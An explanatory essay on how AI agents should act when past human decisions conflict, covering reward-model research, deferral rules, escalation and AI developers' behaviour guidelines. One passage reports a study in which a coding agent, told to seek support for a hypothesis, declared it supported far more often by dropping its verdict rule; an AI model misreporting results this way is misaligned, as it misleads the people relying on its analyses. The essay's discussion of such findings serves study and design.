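The rule can also hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. If 80% of users find this information slightly annoying, scored as −1, and the other 20% value it at +20, then including it has an average value of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons. A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

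### A range instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to learn a range of possible scores for each answer, a method they call distributional preference learning. One version learns an average and a spread. Another divides the scale into steps and learns a probability for each step. Both train on the same comparisons as before, without information about who made them or why. An answer gets a wide range if people's choices about it don't fit a single score.

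To measure how much of the variation the visible text explains, they use

r² = variance between answers / (variance between answers + average variance within an answer)

A value of 1 means that each answer has one definite score, and lower values mean that the model attributes more of the variation to something missing from its input.

They tried this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators were told to choose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied.

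| Training data | r², average and spread | r², steps |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The mixture was detectable in both versions because r² was lowest for the combined data. But a developer with only one dataset couldn't tell from r² alone whether the data combined two instructions, since a value of 0.53 came from the mixed data in one version and from harmlessness alone in the other.

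The range can also make a chatbot more cautious. The researchers collected prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data did so for 25% of the prompts. The version with steps did so for 32% when it compared average scores, but for only 13% when it judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, because harmful answers that some annotators would have found helpful still scored very low there. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was still 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

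This caution suits a choice between safe and harmful answers better than a choice about refunds. If some annotators strongly object to refunds and others strongly object to refusals, both options have a bad worst case, and the rule will favour a bland answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. This includes unrecorded facts, annotators' differing values, and irrational mistakes. A wide range for the refund reply could therefore mean that annotators pictured different customers, disagreed about deadlines, or answered carelessly. The method can find answers that divide people, but someone still has to examine those answers to learn why, as the paper recommends.

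### Which principle wins

Developers sometimes write down principles for annotators or models to follow, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Buyl and colleagues measured how much these principles leave to the judgement of whoever applies them. They used the harmlessness part of the same Anthropic dataset (HH) and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU). Neither dataset comes with a full list of principles, so the researchers took 21 from an earlier project that had asked the public what chatbots should do. For each principle separately, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which of two answers followed it better, if either did.

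The pairs fall into three groups. The principles agree if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other, conflict if they favour different answers, and are indifferent if none favours either. They conflicted in only 15–20% of the pairs.

When the principles agree on which of two responses is better, annotators have nothing to decide, so Buyl and colleagues call a choice against the principles arbitrary. Annotators made such choices in 28.9% of these pairs in the HH dataset and 14.4% in the PKU dataset, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

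Where two principles conflicted, the researchers counted which one the annotators' choice supported. They used these counts to rank the principles, much as chess players are rated by their wins and losses. For the people who labelled HH, rejecting conspiracy theories, cruelty, racism and sexism ranked high, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low, though no principle won every time.

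The researchers compared a model with the human annotators by calculating the share of pairs of principles that the two ranked in opposite order. Identical rankings give 0%, and a random ranking would give about 50%.

| Model | Difference from people, HH | Difference from people, PKU |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 14% | 16% |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B before reinforcement learning | 69% | 51% |
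| Llama-3 8B after it | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B before reinforcement learning | 39% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B after it | 44% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

The reward models learned the human priorities fairly well, but the language models trained on their scores came no closer to those priorities. The small increases after reinforcement learning are within the margin of error. Developers who check only the reward model could therefore wrongly believe that the language model has learned the annotators' judgment.

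The figures for arbitrary choices depend on GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. Fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's own choices were arbitrary, as expected, because the test compares them with its own judgments. The annotators had not received these 21 principles, so some of their "arbitrary" choices may have followed a reasonable principle that wasn't on the list. Llama-3 8B chose against agreed principles in about two thirds of the HH pairs, which is worse than chance and may mean it handled the question format badly.

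The study also treats everyone who labelled a dataset as a single annotator. If the annotators favour helpfulness over caution in 40% of conflicts, the pooled choices don't show whether each person is inconsistent or whether people consistently disagree with one another.

### Do language models keep the human spread?

Today's language models usually give much more uniform answers than people do, even though training a model to imitate people should preserve the proportions in the data. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, such as speaking up or keeping the peace. Ten people chose an action for each dilemma, and 25 models answered each one 20 times.

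Where people were split about evenly, a single model still gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average. Ten models from different families agreed with each other more than 83% of the time. If each model had chosen by coin toss, the average majority would have been 62%. A user who asks a different chatbot for a second opinion will probably get the same advice.

The researchers had told the models to commit to one action, so the models might have presented both sides without that instruction. Taubenfeld and colleagues call the comparison a diagnostic and don't claim that a chatbot should vary its advice to match public opinion. People like consistent answers, but a model that always takes the same side on an open question pushes millions of users toward that side.

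Other studies found similar patterns. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), several models predicted fairly well which brands shoppers would prefer under different promotions, but their answers varied much less than the shoppers'. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models with people on the same risky choices. People ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models clustered in a narrow part of that range.

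Much of the narrowing seems to happen after a model learns to predict text. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers and compared 13 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. On questions where people largely agreed, this training improved the models' predictions of how people would answer by up to 40 points, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming all answers are equally common. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more (correlation −0.94), and on the most divided questions the training made predictions worse.

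Hu and colleagues explain this by the aims of the two stages. A model that learns to predict text pays a heavy penalty for giving a low probability to something people wrote, so it has to cover the whole range. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores highest. In its standard form, which also penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, the best possible result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

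where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Suppose a reward model scores a refund 0.3 higher than a refusal. By the formula for comparisons, this means that about 57% of annotators prefer the refund. If the chatbot starts out choosing each half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of a refund become e³, or about 20 to 1. A preference of 57% among annotators has turned into a refund rate of 95%.

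*SimBench* had assistants state the percentages they expected, which is slightly different from testing their behaviour. A model could correctly predict that people are split 60 to 40 and still recommend a refund every time.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, won't necessarily restore the spread. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) used a temperature of 1.0, which many people assume produces human-like variety, but the model gave one type of sentence the maximum rating every time. At 1.0, a model draws from its own probabilities without changing them, so if training has already made one answer nearly certain, the model will almost always give that answer.

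Showing a model real human decisions works somewhat better. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) gave three language models the role of a seller who sets a minimum price in 60 rounds of an auction. They created 40 sellers for each model, using the age, gender and field of study of real participants in an earlier experiment. The models earned slightly more than the people did, but their prices varied less, with a standard deviation of 8 to 12 compared with 23 for the people.

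The researchers then showed each model the first 30 rounds of a real person's decisions and asked it to continue. They measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's prices and the person's, where 0 means the distributions match. When they told the models to copy the person, the gap fell from 0.62 to 0.31, though the models' prices still varied less than people's. When they told the models to aim for profit and use the history only for reference, the gap was still only about 0.40. It was no larger when they also explained the best strategy, so the person's decisions still influenced the models even after the models had learned how to do better.

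Matching people's choices more closely doesn't mean making them for the same reasons, as *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) cautions.

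## What should an AI agent do when past practice is divided?

An agent that has learned from the refund file still has to decide how to handle the 101st late request. It could do what staff did most often, or grant 60% of such requests at random. It could take whichever action is easiest to undo, apply a written rule, look for a fact that explains the split, or ask someone.

### Six ways to use a divided record

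An agent that follows the majority to respect past practice can get different answers depending on which cases it counts. At the desk of Ines, Tom and Ravi, staff granted most late requests, but they refused 40 of the 75 that came without a reason. If the agent granted every late request because staff granted most of them, it would go against what staff usually did when a customer gave no reason. The majority also depends on who took the calls. If Ines had taken all of Ravi's calls, the desk would have granted 45 of those 75 requests, even though nobody's opinion of late refunds had changed.

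An agent that grants refunds at random, at the same rate as staff did, keeps the refund budget steady. But if staff had reasons for their decisions, the refunds go to the wrong people, and if they had none, customers still depend on luck. Random choice can be useful, as when ticket inspectors choose trains at random so that passengers can't predict which ones will be checked, or when a firm randomises refunds to learn what they achieve. In those cases someone sets the rate to suit the purpose, and the old rate of 60% is unlikely to be the best one.

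A reversible action leaves time to settle the question. Refusing a refund is easier for the desk to reverse than granting one, because it can still pay tomorrow but would struggle to get money back from a customer. But refusing is riskier for the customer, who may never ask again. Keeping the request open until Friday would be easier for both of them to undo, though it would mean a few days' delay.

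A written rule makes the answer predictable and gives a refused customer something to challenge. But staff may have stopped following it. Under the strict manual described earlier, which allows late refunds only for illness, 35 of the 60 refunds broke the rule. An agent can justify following the manual, but it should also tell the manager about those 35 refunds, because the manager may have approved the leniency in a meeting and never updated the manual.

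The last two policies overlap, because asking is one way to find a missing fact. The agent can search emails and call recordings, or ask the customer about the delay. But only the manager can decide whether the desk should be lenient, and searching the customer's file more thoroughly won't settle that.

| Policy | If the split was noise | If it was discretion | If it was hidden context |
|---|---|---|---|
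| Follow the majority | consistent, but possibly the worse option | turns a common habit into a policy nobody chose | wrong for the minority who had a reason |
| Sample in the old proportions | keeps the luck of the draw | keeps the luck of the draw | often gives each action to the wrong people |
| Take the safest or most reversible action | limits the harm, often at some cost | acceptable if permitted | limits the harm until someone finds the fact |
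| Follow a stated rule | good if the rule is sound | good if the principal still wants it | good only if the rule mentions the fact |
| Look for the missing fact | wasted effort | mostly wasted effort | the right approach |
| Ask | ask the principal once which option is better | ask the principal, or the person affected | ask whoever knows the fact |

If the split was noise, the agent should make one well-founded choice and apply it to everyone. The studies of judgment showed that a consistent formula can be more accurate than the judge it copies, but it will repeat any consistent prejudice in that judge's decisions. The agent therefore needs a better basis than the average of past decisions, such as evidence about outcomes or a rule the principal has approved.

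When a decision is a matter of discretion, the agent has to work out whose choice it is. If two treatments are equally good and differ only in their side effects, the patient should choose. A customer's preference is less useful in deciding a refund, since nearly everyone would like the money. In that case the agent should follow the firm's policy, as long as the law and the firm's promises to customers allow it.

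### Drug A or drug B

An agent often won't know which reading is right, so it has to compare policies under each one. Suppose doctors gave drug A to 70% of a group of patients with identical records, and drug B to the other 30%. Perhaps the 30% were allergic to A and told their doctors, who never wrote it down. Or perhaps nobody was allergic, the doctors chose out of habit, and A is the better drug.

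An allergic reaction counts as 10 on the hospital's scale for comparing harms, and giving B to someone who could have taken A counts as 1. Asking the patient about allergies always counts as 0.5. We assume for now that the patient answers correctly and the agent then gives the right drug.

| Policy | Expected cost if 30% are allergic | Expected cost if the split was noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0 |
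| Sample, 70% A and 30% B | 0.3 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 1 = 2.31 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Always give B | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Following the majority is the best policy in one column and the worst in the other. To combine the columns, let *q* be the probability that the hidden-allergy reading is right. The expected costs are then:

always A = 3*q*

sampling = 0.3 + 2.01*q*

always B = 1 − 0.3*q*

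asking = 0.5

Asking has an average loss of 0.5, and always giving A has an average loss of 3*q*, so asking is better than A when *q* is above one in six. Asking is always better than B, which has an average loss of at least 0.7 whatever *q* is. So the agent should give A if it thinks the chance of a hidden allergy is below one in six, and ask if it is higher. An agent that is 80% sure the doctors were just following habit should still ask, because giving A would have an average loss of 0.6.

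Sampling can't have a lower expected cost than always choosing the drug with the lower cost, because its expected cost is a weighted average of the two drugs' costs. This is true for any costs and any proportions, as long as the agent gains nothing from the randomness itself.

As with the three refund desks, the split doesn't help the agent estimate *q*. The agent needs other evidence, such as doctors' notes that mention rashes or a pattern of reactions among patients who got A.

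### When it is better to act

Changing the costs can make asking much more attractive or not worthwhile at all:

| Change to the example | Best policy |
|---|---|
| A reaction costs 100 | ask if *q* is above 1/60, otherwise give A |
| A reaction costs 1.5 | give A, whatever *q* is |
| Asking costs 0.8 | give A if *q* is below 0.27, ask if it is between 0.27 and 0.67, give B if it is higher |
| Asking costs 1, or nobody can answer | give A if *q* is below 0.30, otherwise give B |

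In the second row, a reaction is a mild rash. Even if the agent were certain about the allergies, giving A to everyone would cause an average loss of only 0.45, less than the loss from asking the question.

In the last row, the patient is unconscious. If the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the doctors were responding to an allergy, the expected loss is 1.2 for giving A and 0.88 for giving B. The agent should then give B, even though most patients did not get it and the agent thinks the allergy explanation is probably wrong.

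A question is not worth asking if it adds a loss of more than about 0.91. That is the expected loss from the better drug when *q* is 0.30, where the agent has most to gain from an answer. Mistaken answers lower this limit. If one allergic patient in ten forgets to mention the allergy, asking has an expected loss of 0.8 under the allergy reading, and giving everyone B becomes the option with the lower expected loss.

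At the refund desk, asking the customer a question takes seconds, but the answers may become less reliable. Once people learn that a hospital stay gets them a refund, some will invent one. For an $8 cable, the agent could reasonably grant the refund without asking if the manual allows it.

The third reading is discretion, where the two drugs are equally good under the guidelines and patients care only about the side effects. Suppose that getting the less preferred drug is a loss of 1 and that 80% of patients would prefer A. Giving everyone A then has an average loss of 0.2, again less than the loss from asking. Better still, the agent could tell patients that it suggests A and that B is available, so only those who mind need to reply. Patients often have a right to hear about alternatives, which the average loss doesn't account for.

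Each of these questions concerns one patient, but the right reading of the old file is the same for every patient, so the agent could ask the doctors once. Suppose it has 1,000 patients to treat, *q* is 0.5, and finding out why the doctors chose B costs 20 in total. If the reason was allergies, the agent then asks each patient, which costs another 500. If it was habit, the agent gives everyone A at no further cost. The expected total is 20 + 250 = 270, compared with 500 for asking every patient from the start.

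*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes software that works in roughly this way. It sorts the choices that AI systems made in large collections of data analyses. When the evidence doesn't settle whether two choices are really the same, the software asks the person in charge, and a script then applies that person's answer the same way every time.

### One agent in place of many people

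When an agent handles every request, people are no longer treated unfairly because they reached Tom instead of Ines, who would have paid. But the consequences of a mistake also become less predictable.

Suppose 100 clerks handle 100 requests each, and each clerk independently has a 10% chance of misunderstanding the refund policy and getting every case wrong. On average, 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions will be wrong, and the number will usually be between 400 and 1,600. If a single agent handles all 10,000 requests and has the same 10% chance of misunderstanding the policy, the average is still 1,000, but there is a 90% chance that every decision is right and a 10% chance that every decision is wrong.

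The single mistake is easier to correct, because the firm has to change only one system, but it may be harder to notice. When clerks disagree, a refused customer can point to a friend who got a refund, and a manager may wonder why the numbers differ. If the agent refuses everyone, neither happens. The firm also loses the variation it could have learned from, unless it has the agent decide some routine requests at random for three months before settling on one rule. A hospital couldn't responsibly choose between drugs A and B at random until it had ruled out the allergy.

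However, AI systems don't always settle on one approach. In an earlier study of immigration and public support for social policy, 73 research teams analysed the same data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same task to two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did it 20 times, with no memory of its previous attempts.

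Codex's methods were about as varied as those of the human teams. Claude Code ran almost three times as many statistical models as Codex. Both agents, like the human teams, most often found no clear effect. Balaji and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Bertran and colleagues, which found that AI analysts' conclusions also varied about as much as those of human teams. The conclusions depended on the AI model and the persona the researchers gave it.

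But Alizadeh and colleagues' results do show some narrowing. Claude Code found a significant positive effect in only 3.8% of its models, compared with 19.4% for a sample of 20 human teams. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, which Claude Code used in 70% of its runs. When the outcome was an overall score for support for social policy, both agents' estimates differed from the human estimates in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both agents tended to build this score from a more uniform set of survey questions.

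A data analysis involves dozens of choices, so two runs can diverge at many points. A refund is a single choice, more like the dilemmas Taubenfeld and colleagues studied, on which each model nearly always repeated its own advice. A firm can check its own agent by running it repeatedly on the same request. Even if the answers vary, they would not replace the disagreement the firm lost. Ines and Tom disagreed because they had different views of deadlines, whereas an agent that gives two answers to one request may just be inconsistent.

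Another experiment in the same study is more worrying for a firm that relies on one agent. Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. It mostly did this by omitting the rule for turning estimates into a verdict rather than loosening it. Giving the agents the outlook of a researcher who opposes immigration changed their methods but not their conclusions.

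One sentence in an agent's instructions could change every refund decision overnight. A manager who wanted the same change from 100 clerks would have to tell them all, and some would probably object. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that variety is useful in choosing methods, but that drawing a conclusion from the results requires discipline. For the refund agent, this would mean setting the rule before it sees the request and having it record which rule it applied.

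### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI wants the model to cover every likely meaning of an ambiguous request if it can, and otherwise to seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. The German technology site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with the user first if a supplier's bank details have changed. In terms of the drug example,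 the changed details make an expensive mistake more likely, and asking takes little effort.

The previous version, from OpenAI (2025), covers this trade-off in more detail. If a user's intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several interpretations, or make a safe guess, and state its assumptions. When it acts in the world, it should minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for example, it can offer to archive them instead. But OpenAI also warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions get used to approving everything. Each such question therefore takes the user's time and also makes their answer to the next one less reliable.

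Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version moved the section on side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can override. He still finds the new document similar to the old one overall.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the 2026 version of the Model Spec, models should follow relevant social and professional norms. A norm is different from a record of what people did. Doctors are supposed to ask about allergies before they prescribe, regardless of the 70–30 split, so an agent that followed this norm would not need the calculation above. There may be no such norm for refunds that are two days late, which could be why Ines and Tom disagree. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

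*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude models should look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, neither too literal nor too liberal, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also says that asking more questions than necessary on simple tasks makes Claude annoying and less useful.

Finding that interpretation includes respecting unstated standards. In one of their examples, Claude shouldn't switch to a different programming language from the one the user is working in. This is easy to apply when all the existing code is in one language. If half of a project is in Python and half in Java, the agent can't tell from the existing code which to use for a new part.

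Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules, since rules can lead to bad results in situations nobody foresaw. They favor rules when errors would be severe, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. The first reason supports always asking about allergies. The third supports a fixed limit for late refunds, because a customer who knows the agent can make exceptions has a reason to keep arguing.

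They also want Claude to respect reasonable product decisions by the businesses that use it, without demanding a justification. If the refund firm decides to refuse all late requests that don't include a reason, Claude may say the policy seems harsh, but should normally apply it.

### Why a past exception is not permission

Suppose the file contains one refund, approved by Ines, for a request that came 40 days late, although the manual allows at most seven. A customer with the same product and the same delay now writes to the agent. The old case shows that a refund is possible in practice, but it could be a poor guide for several reasons.

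Ines may have known something about the first customer that she didn't record. She may have had her manager's approval for that one case, or she may have broken the rules. Even if she was right to make the exception and had the authority to, that authority may not extend to the firm's software. And if Ines made an exception for one in every 200 very late requests, an agent that treated her decision as a rule would grant 200 times as many.

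OpenAI's guidance supports this distinction. In the 2025 version, text that a model retrieves with a tool has no authority as an instruction unless someone with authority grants it. An old case that the agent looks up is therefore information about what happened, not an order to repeat it. Mowshowitz reports that the ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged in 2026. According to KIberblick, the new version adds that a preference the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model also shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user describes it that way.

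The agent might predict the manager's decision very accurately, but in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns the model not to treat such a prediction as "a decision the user has already made". If the firm has left a choice to the agent and the agent is 95% sure of the answer, asking wastes time and the agent should usually act. A seven-day limit is different, because its purpose is to leave longer delays to someone else. In the 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to stay within the scope it has agreed with the user, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, and to ask for a wider scope if it needs one.

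A stronger objection is that people often learn what is allowed by watching what others do. If a manager reviews the refunds every month and never complains about the very late ones, a new clerk could reasonably conclude that they are fine. Practice can create permission in this way, but only if someone with authority knew about it and didn't object. A log that records the refund and the clerk's name doesn't show whether the manager reviewed it.

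Courts treat earlier rulings as binding because the legal system gives those rulings authority, and judges publish reasons that help later courts decide whether a new case is similar enough. A firm could likewise tell its agent to follow past decisions and have staff record their reasons. The agent would still not know what to do where the decisions conflict, as they do for requests that are two days late.

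The agent should still take the earlier refund into account, because fairness gives the firm some reason to treat the second customer as it treated the first. It can tell the customer that it isn't authorized to approve the request, show the manager both cases, and ask whether to make the exception again. The manager might approve this one refund or change the limit for everyone.

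## When should the agent hand the decision to a person, and to whom?

The refund request that came 40 days late had to go to the manager because only the manager could approve it. An agent may also hand over a case it is allowed to decide when a person would probably decide it better. Computer scientists have mostly studied this second kind of handover.

### Learning to defer

A model that can decline to answer usually declines when its uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit, regardless of who receives the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed that the model should also learn the strengths and weaknesses of the person receiving the case, and called this learning to defer. In their example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

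Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that minimises mistakes. With a cost for asking, the agent should hand over a case with recorded features X if

P(person wrong | X) + c < P(agent wrong | X)

where c is the cost of asking, on a scale where one mistake costs 1. If some mistakes are worse than others, expected losses replace the two probabilities.

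Suppose the refund desk has to judge whether goods broke in transit or in the customer's hands, and c is 0.05:

| Request | Agent's error rate | Clerk's error rate plus c | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 0.30 | 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40 | agent |
| Goods with earlier repairs | 0.10 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 | clerk |
| New goods, clear photograph | 0.04 | 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 | agent |

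The agent decides the cases with blurred photographs itself because the clerks get more of them wrong than it does, even though these are the cases it is least sure about. It hands the cases about repaired goods to a person, although it gets nine out of ten of them right.

Developers can estimate these error rates from past cases that include the person's decision and the correct answer. Mozannar and Sontag train the model's predictions and its handover rule together. A simple model can then specialize in the cases that the expert gets wrong, instead of being trained to be fairly good at all of them.

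Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, using simulated decision-makers who had information that the model lacked. In one experiment, they reversed 30% of the simulated person's predictions about younger defendants, which made that person less accurate overall than the model. Combining the person and the model still gave the best results, and the model learned to hand mostly older defendants' cases to the person. Real people would be harder to learn from, because the simulated person's extra information was whether the defendant went on to commit a violent crime, which no judge could know in advance.

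### Confident because a fact is missing

Hidden context can make the agent's estimate of its own error rate badly wrong. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 patients in the drug example. The 300 with an allergy told their doctors and got drug B. The other 700 got drug A, and none of them had a reaction. Nothing else in the record distinguishes the two groups, so the model predicts that A is safe for everyone. If it gave A to the next 1,000 patients, about 300 would react. More records of this kind would increase the model's confidence without correcting the error.

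The only sign of trouble in this file is that doctors avoided an apparently safe drug in 30% of patients. An agent can look for such signs by comparing its preferred action with what people did in apparently identical cases. If many of them chose differently, the agent should find out why before relying on its own confidence.

The warning will sometimes be false, because the doctors may have been following habit. It will also miss rare facts, because past practice would look almost uniform if, for example, only one patient in 500 were allergic.

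To catch such cases, the agent needs to send people some decisions even when its confidence is high. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) analyses an agent that learns as it handles cases, while its human experts have a queue of work. The paper proves that any efficient learner must keep collecting expert answers even at confidence levels where the best policy is to act alone. The minimum number of these answers grows with the logarithm of the total number of cases, so it rises by only about half when the total goes from 10,000 to a million.

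An agent that predicts what staff would do, instead of what would turn out well, has the opposite problem. On the 100 late refund requests, its predictions can be right at most 60% of the time. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an agent with accurate estimates of its own reliability should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, that threshold is 75%. The agent falls short of it, so it would keep handing every late request to a person, even if the original split was pure chance.

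### Where a person's opinion adds information

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a way to find the cases where human judgment is most likely to help. They extend the swapping test from the emergency-room study to data such as X-rays, where no two cases match exactly. They begin with a set of models and look for groups of cases within which none of these models can predict the outcome. Formally, a group S is indistinguishable if every model f in the set satisfies

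|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number and the covariance measures how far prediction and outcome rise and fall together. The models may know that patients in one group are sicker than those in another, but they can hardly tell the patients within a group apart.

The next step is to compare a person's judgments with the outcomes inside each group. If the two clearly vary together, the person is adding information that the models miss. A simple formula that uses the person's judgment then has a squared error lower than that of any model in the set by at least four times the square of the covariance between judgments and outcomes, minus 2α.

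The researchers applied this to 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms that look for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, three radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms. But there were 148 patients, 29.6% of the total, for whom all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapse. The published percentages for this group correspond to these counts:

| | Collapses found, of 106 | Patients correctly cleared, of 42 | Correct in total, of 148 |
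|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperform every algorithm in this group of cases, using a measure that gives no credit for giving the same answer in every case. But handing the whole group to a radiologist would barely increase the number of correct diagnoses. Radiologist 1, for example, would prevent 18 false alarms but miss 17 collapsed lungs.

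The radiologist's opinion is still useful evidence. Before hearing it, we would give a patient in this group a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. If Radiologist 1 sees a collapse too, the chance rises to 79%, and if not, it falls to 49%. A hospital could respond to that disagreement by ordering another test instead of deferring to either side.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, as the algorithms did, so they contributed by reading the images differently and not by drawing on hidden context. A majority vote of five other radiologists determined the correct answer, and those five may share some of the first group's habits.

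The 100 late refund requests form an indistinguishable group because their recorded features are the same. But the test also needs outcomes that show which decisions were right. To get those outcomes for a request that is two days late, the desk would first have to decide what counts as a good refund.

### Better information or the right to decide

The deferral rule compares error rates and costs but doesn't account for authority. It would let an agent approve refunds above its limit whenever the agent made fewer mistakes than the manager. But the firm has reserved those decisions for someone who answers for its money and can change its policy, whether or not that person is more accurate.

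The bail algorithm did better than about 90% of the judges, but the law gives bail decisions to judges. A patient choosing between two treatments may predict the side effects less accurately than a medical model, but the patient has to live with them. In such cases the agent should offer its prediction and leave the choice to the person.

If the agent leaves the decision to a person, some customers or defendants will get worse decisions. That is a good argument for changing who decides, and the agent can help by showing the manager how its suggestions would have turned out, but it doesn't justify the agent making the decision on its own. The agent's accuracy is also measured against a target that someone chose. Predicting repeat purchases very well doesn't settle whether the firm should care more about repeat purchases or about enforcing its deadlines.

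In a similar caution about their own method, Alur and colleagues note that human decision-makers can be essential for accountability even where the statistics favour automation.

The right to decide has limits too. If Tom refuses callers with foreign accents, sending him their requests means they will be refused on forbidden grounds. Madras and colleagues recommend that a model send a decision-maker fewer cases from a group that the decision-maker treats unfairly. When the agent may not decide such a case itself, it should send the case to someone else with the same authority and report the pattern.

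### Choosing the person

Early work on learning to defer assumed a single expert. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), researchers extended the main training methods to several experts in 2023. These methods can learn who is most accurate on which cases, but an agent also needs to know what it is asking for:

| What the agent lacks | Whom to ask | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
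| a fact about the case | whoever knows it | the customer, or the courier who delivered the parcel |
| permission | whoever can grant it | the manager |
| skill in weighing the known facts | someone whose past judgments turned out well | the clerk who best recognises damage in transit |

The agent may need to consult more than one person about a case. Suppose a customer asks for a refund 40 days late because of a long illness. The manager has to approve the refund but shouldn't have to guess why the request was late, so the agent should ask the customer first and include the reason when it asks the manager to decide.

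A job title is a poor guide to skill, since only some of the bail judges improved on the algorithm when they overrode it. Even if the agent can reliably rank clerks by skill, sending every difficult case to the best one will create a queue, and that clerk may become less careful.

An agent that chooses who decides a request can also end up choosing the answer. Suppose Ines grants late requests made without a reason, Tom refuses them, and the agent can send such a request to either of them. If the agent picks whoever is likely to agree with its own suggestion, that person's approval means very little. The firm should therefore fix who receives which requests, or assign requests at random among qualified people.

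### One question or the whole case

If a single fact is missing, asking the customer for it is faster and fairer than handing the case to a person. Handing over a late request, for example, takes ten minutes of a clerk's time, and the result may depend on which clerk gets it. The agent can instead ask in seconds whether anything prevented an earlier request, then apply the same rule to everyone who gives the same answer.

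*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) mathematically separates asking an expert from adopting the expert's answer, so that the agent can correct the answer before using it. In ordinary learning to defer, an agent that selects an expert uses the expert's answer unchanged.

Handing over the whole case is better when the agent can't tell what information is missing. A nurse may notice that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests, which a question about blood pressure wouldn't reveal. The agent can ask whether there is anything else it should know, but someone who sees the patient may need to make the decision. Handing over the case is also better when a person has the right to decide, because asking them for a fact and then deciding alone doesn't respect that right.

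### Do agents ask when they should?

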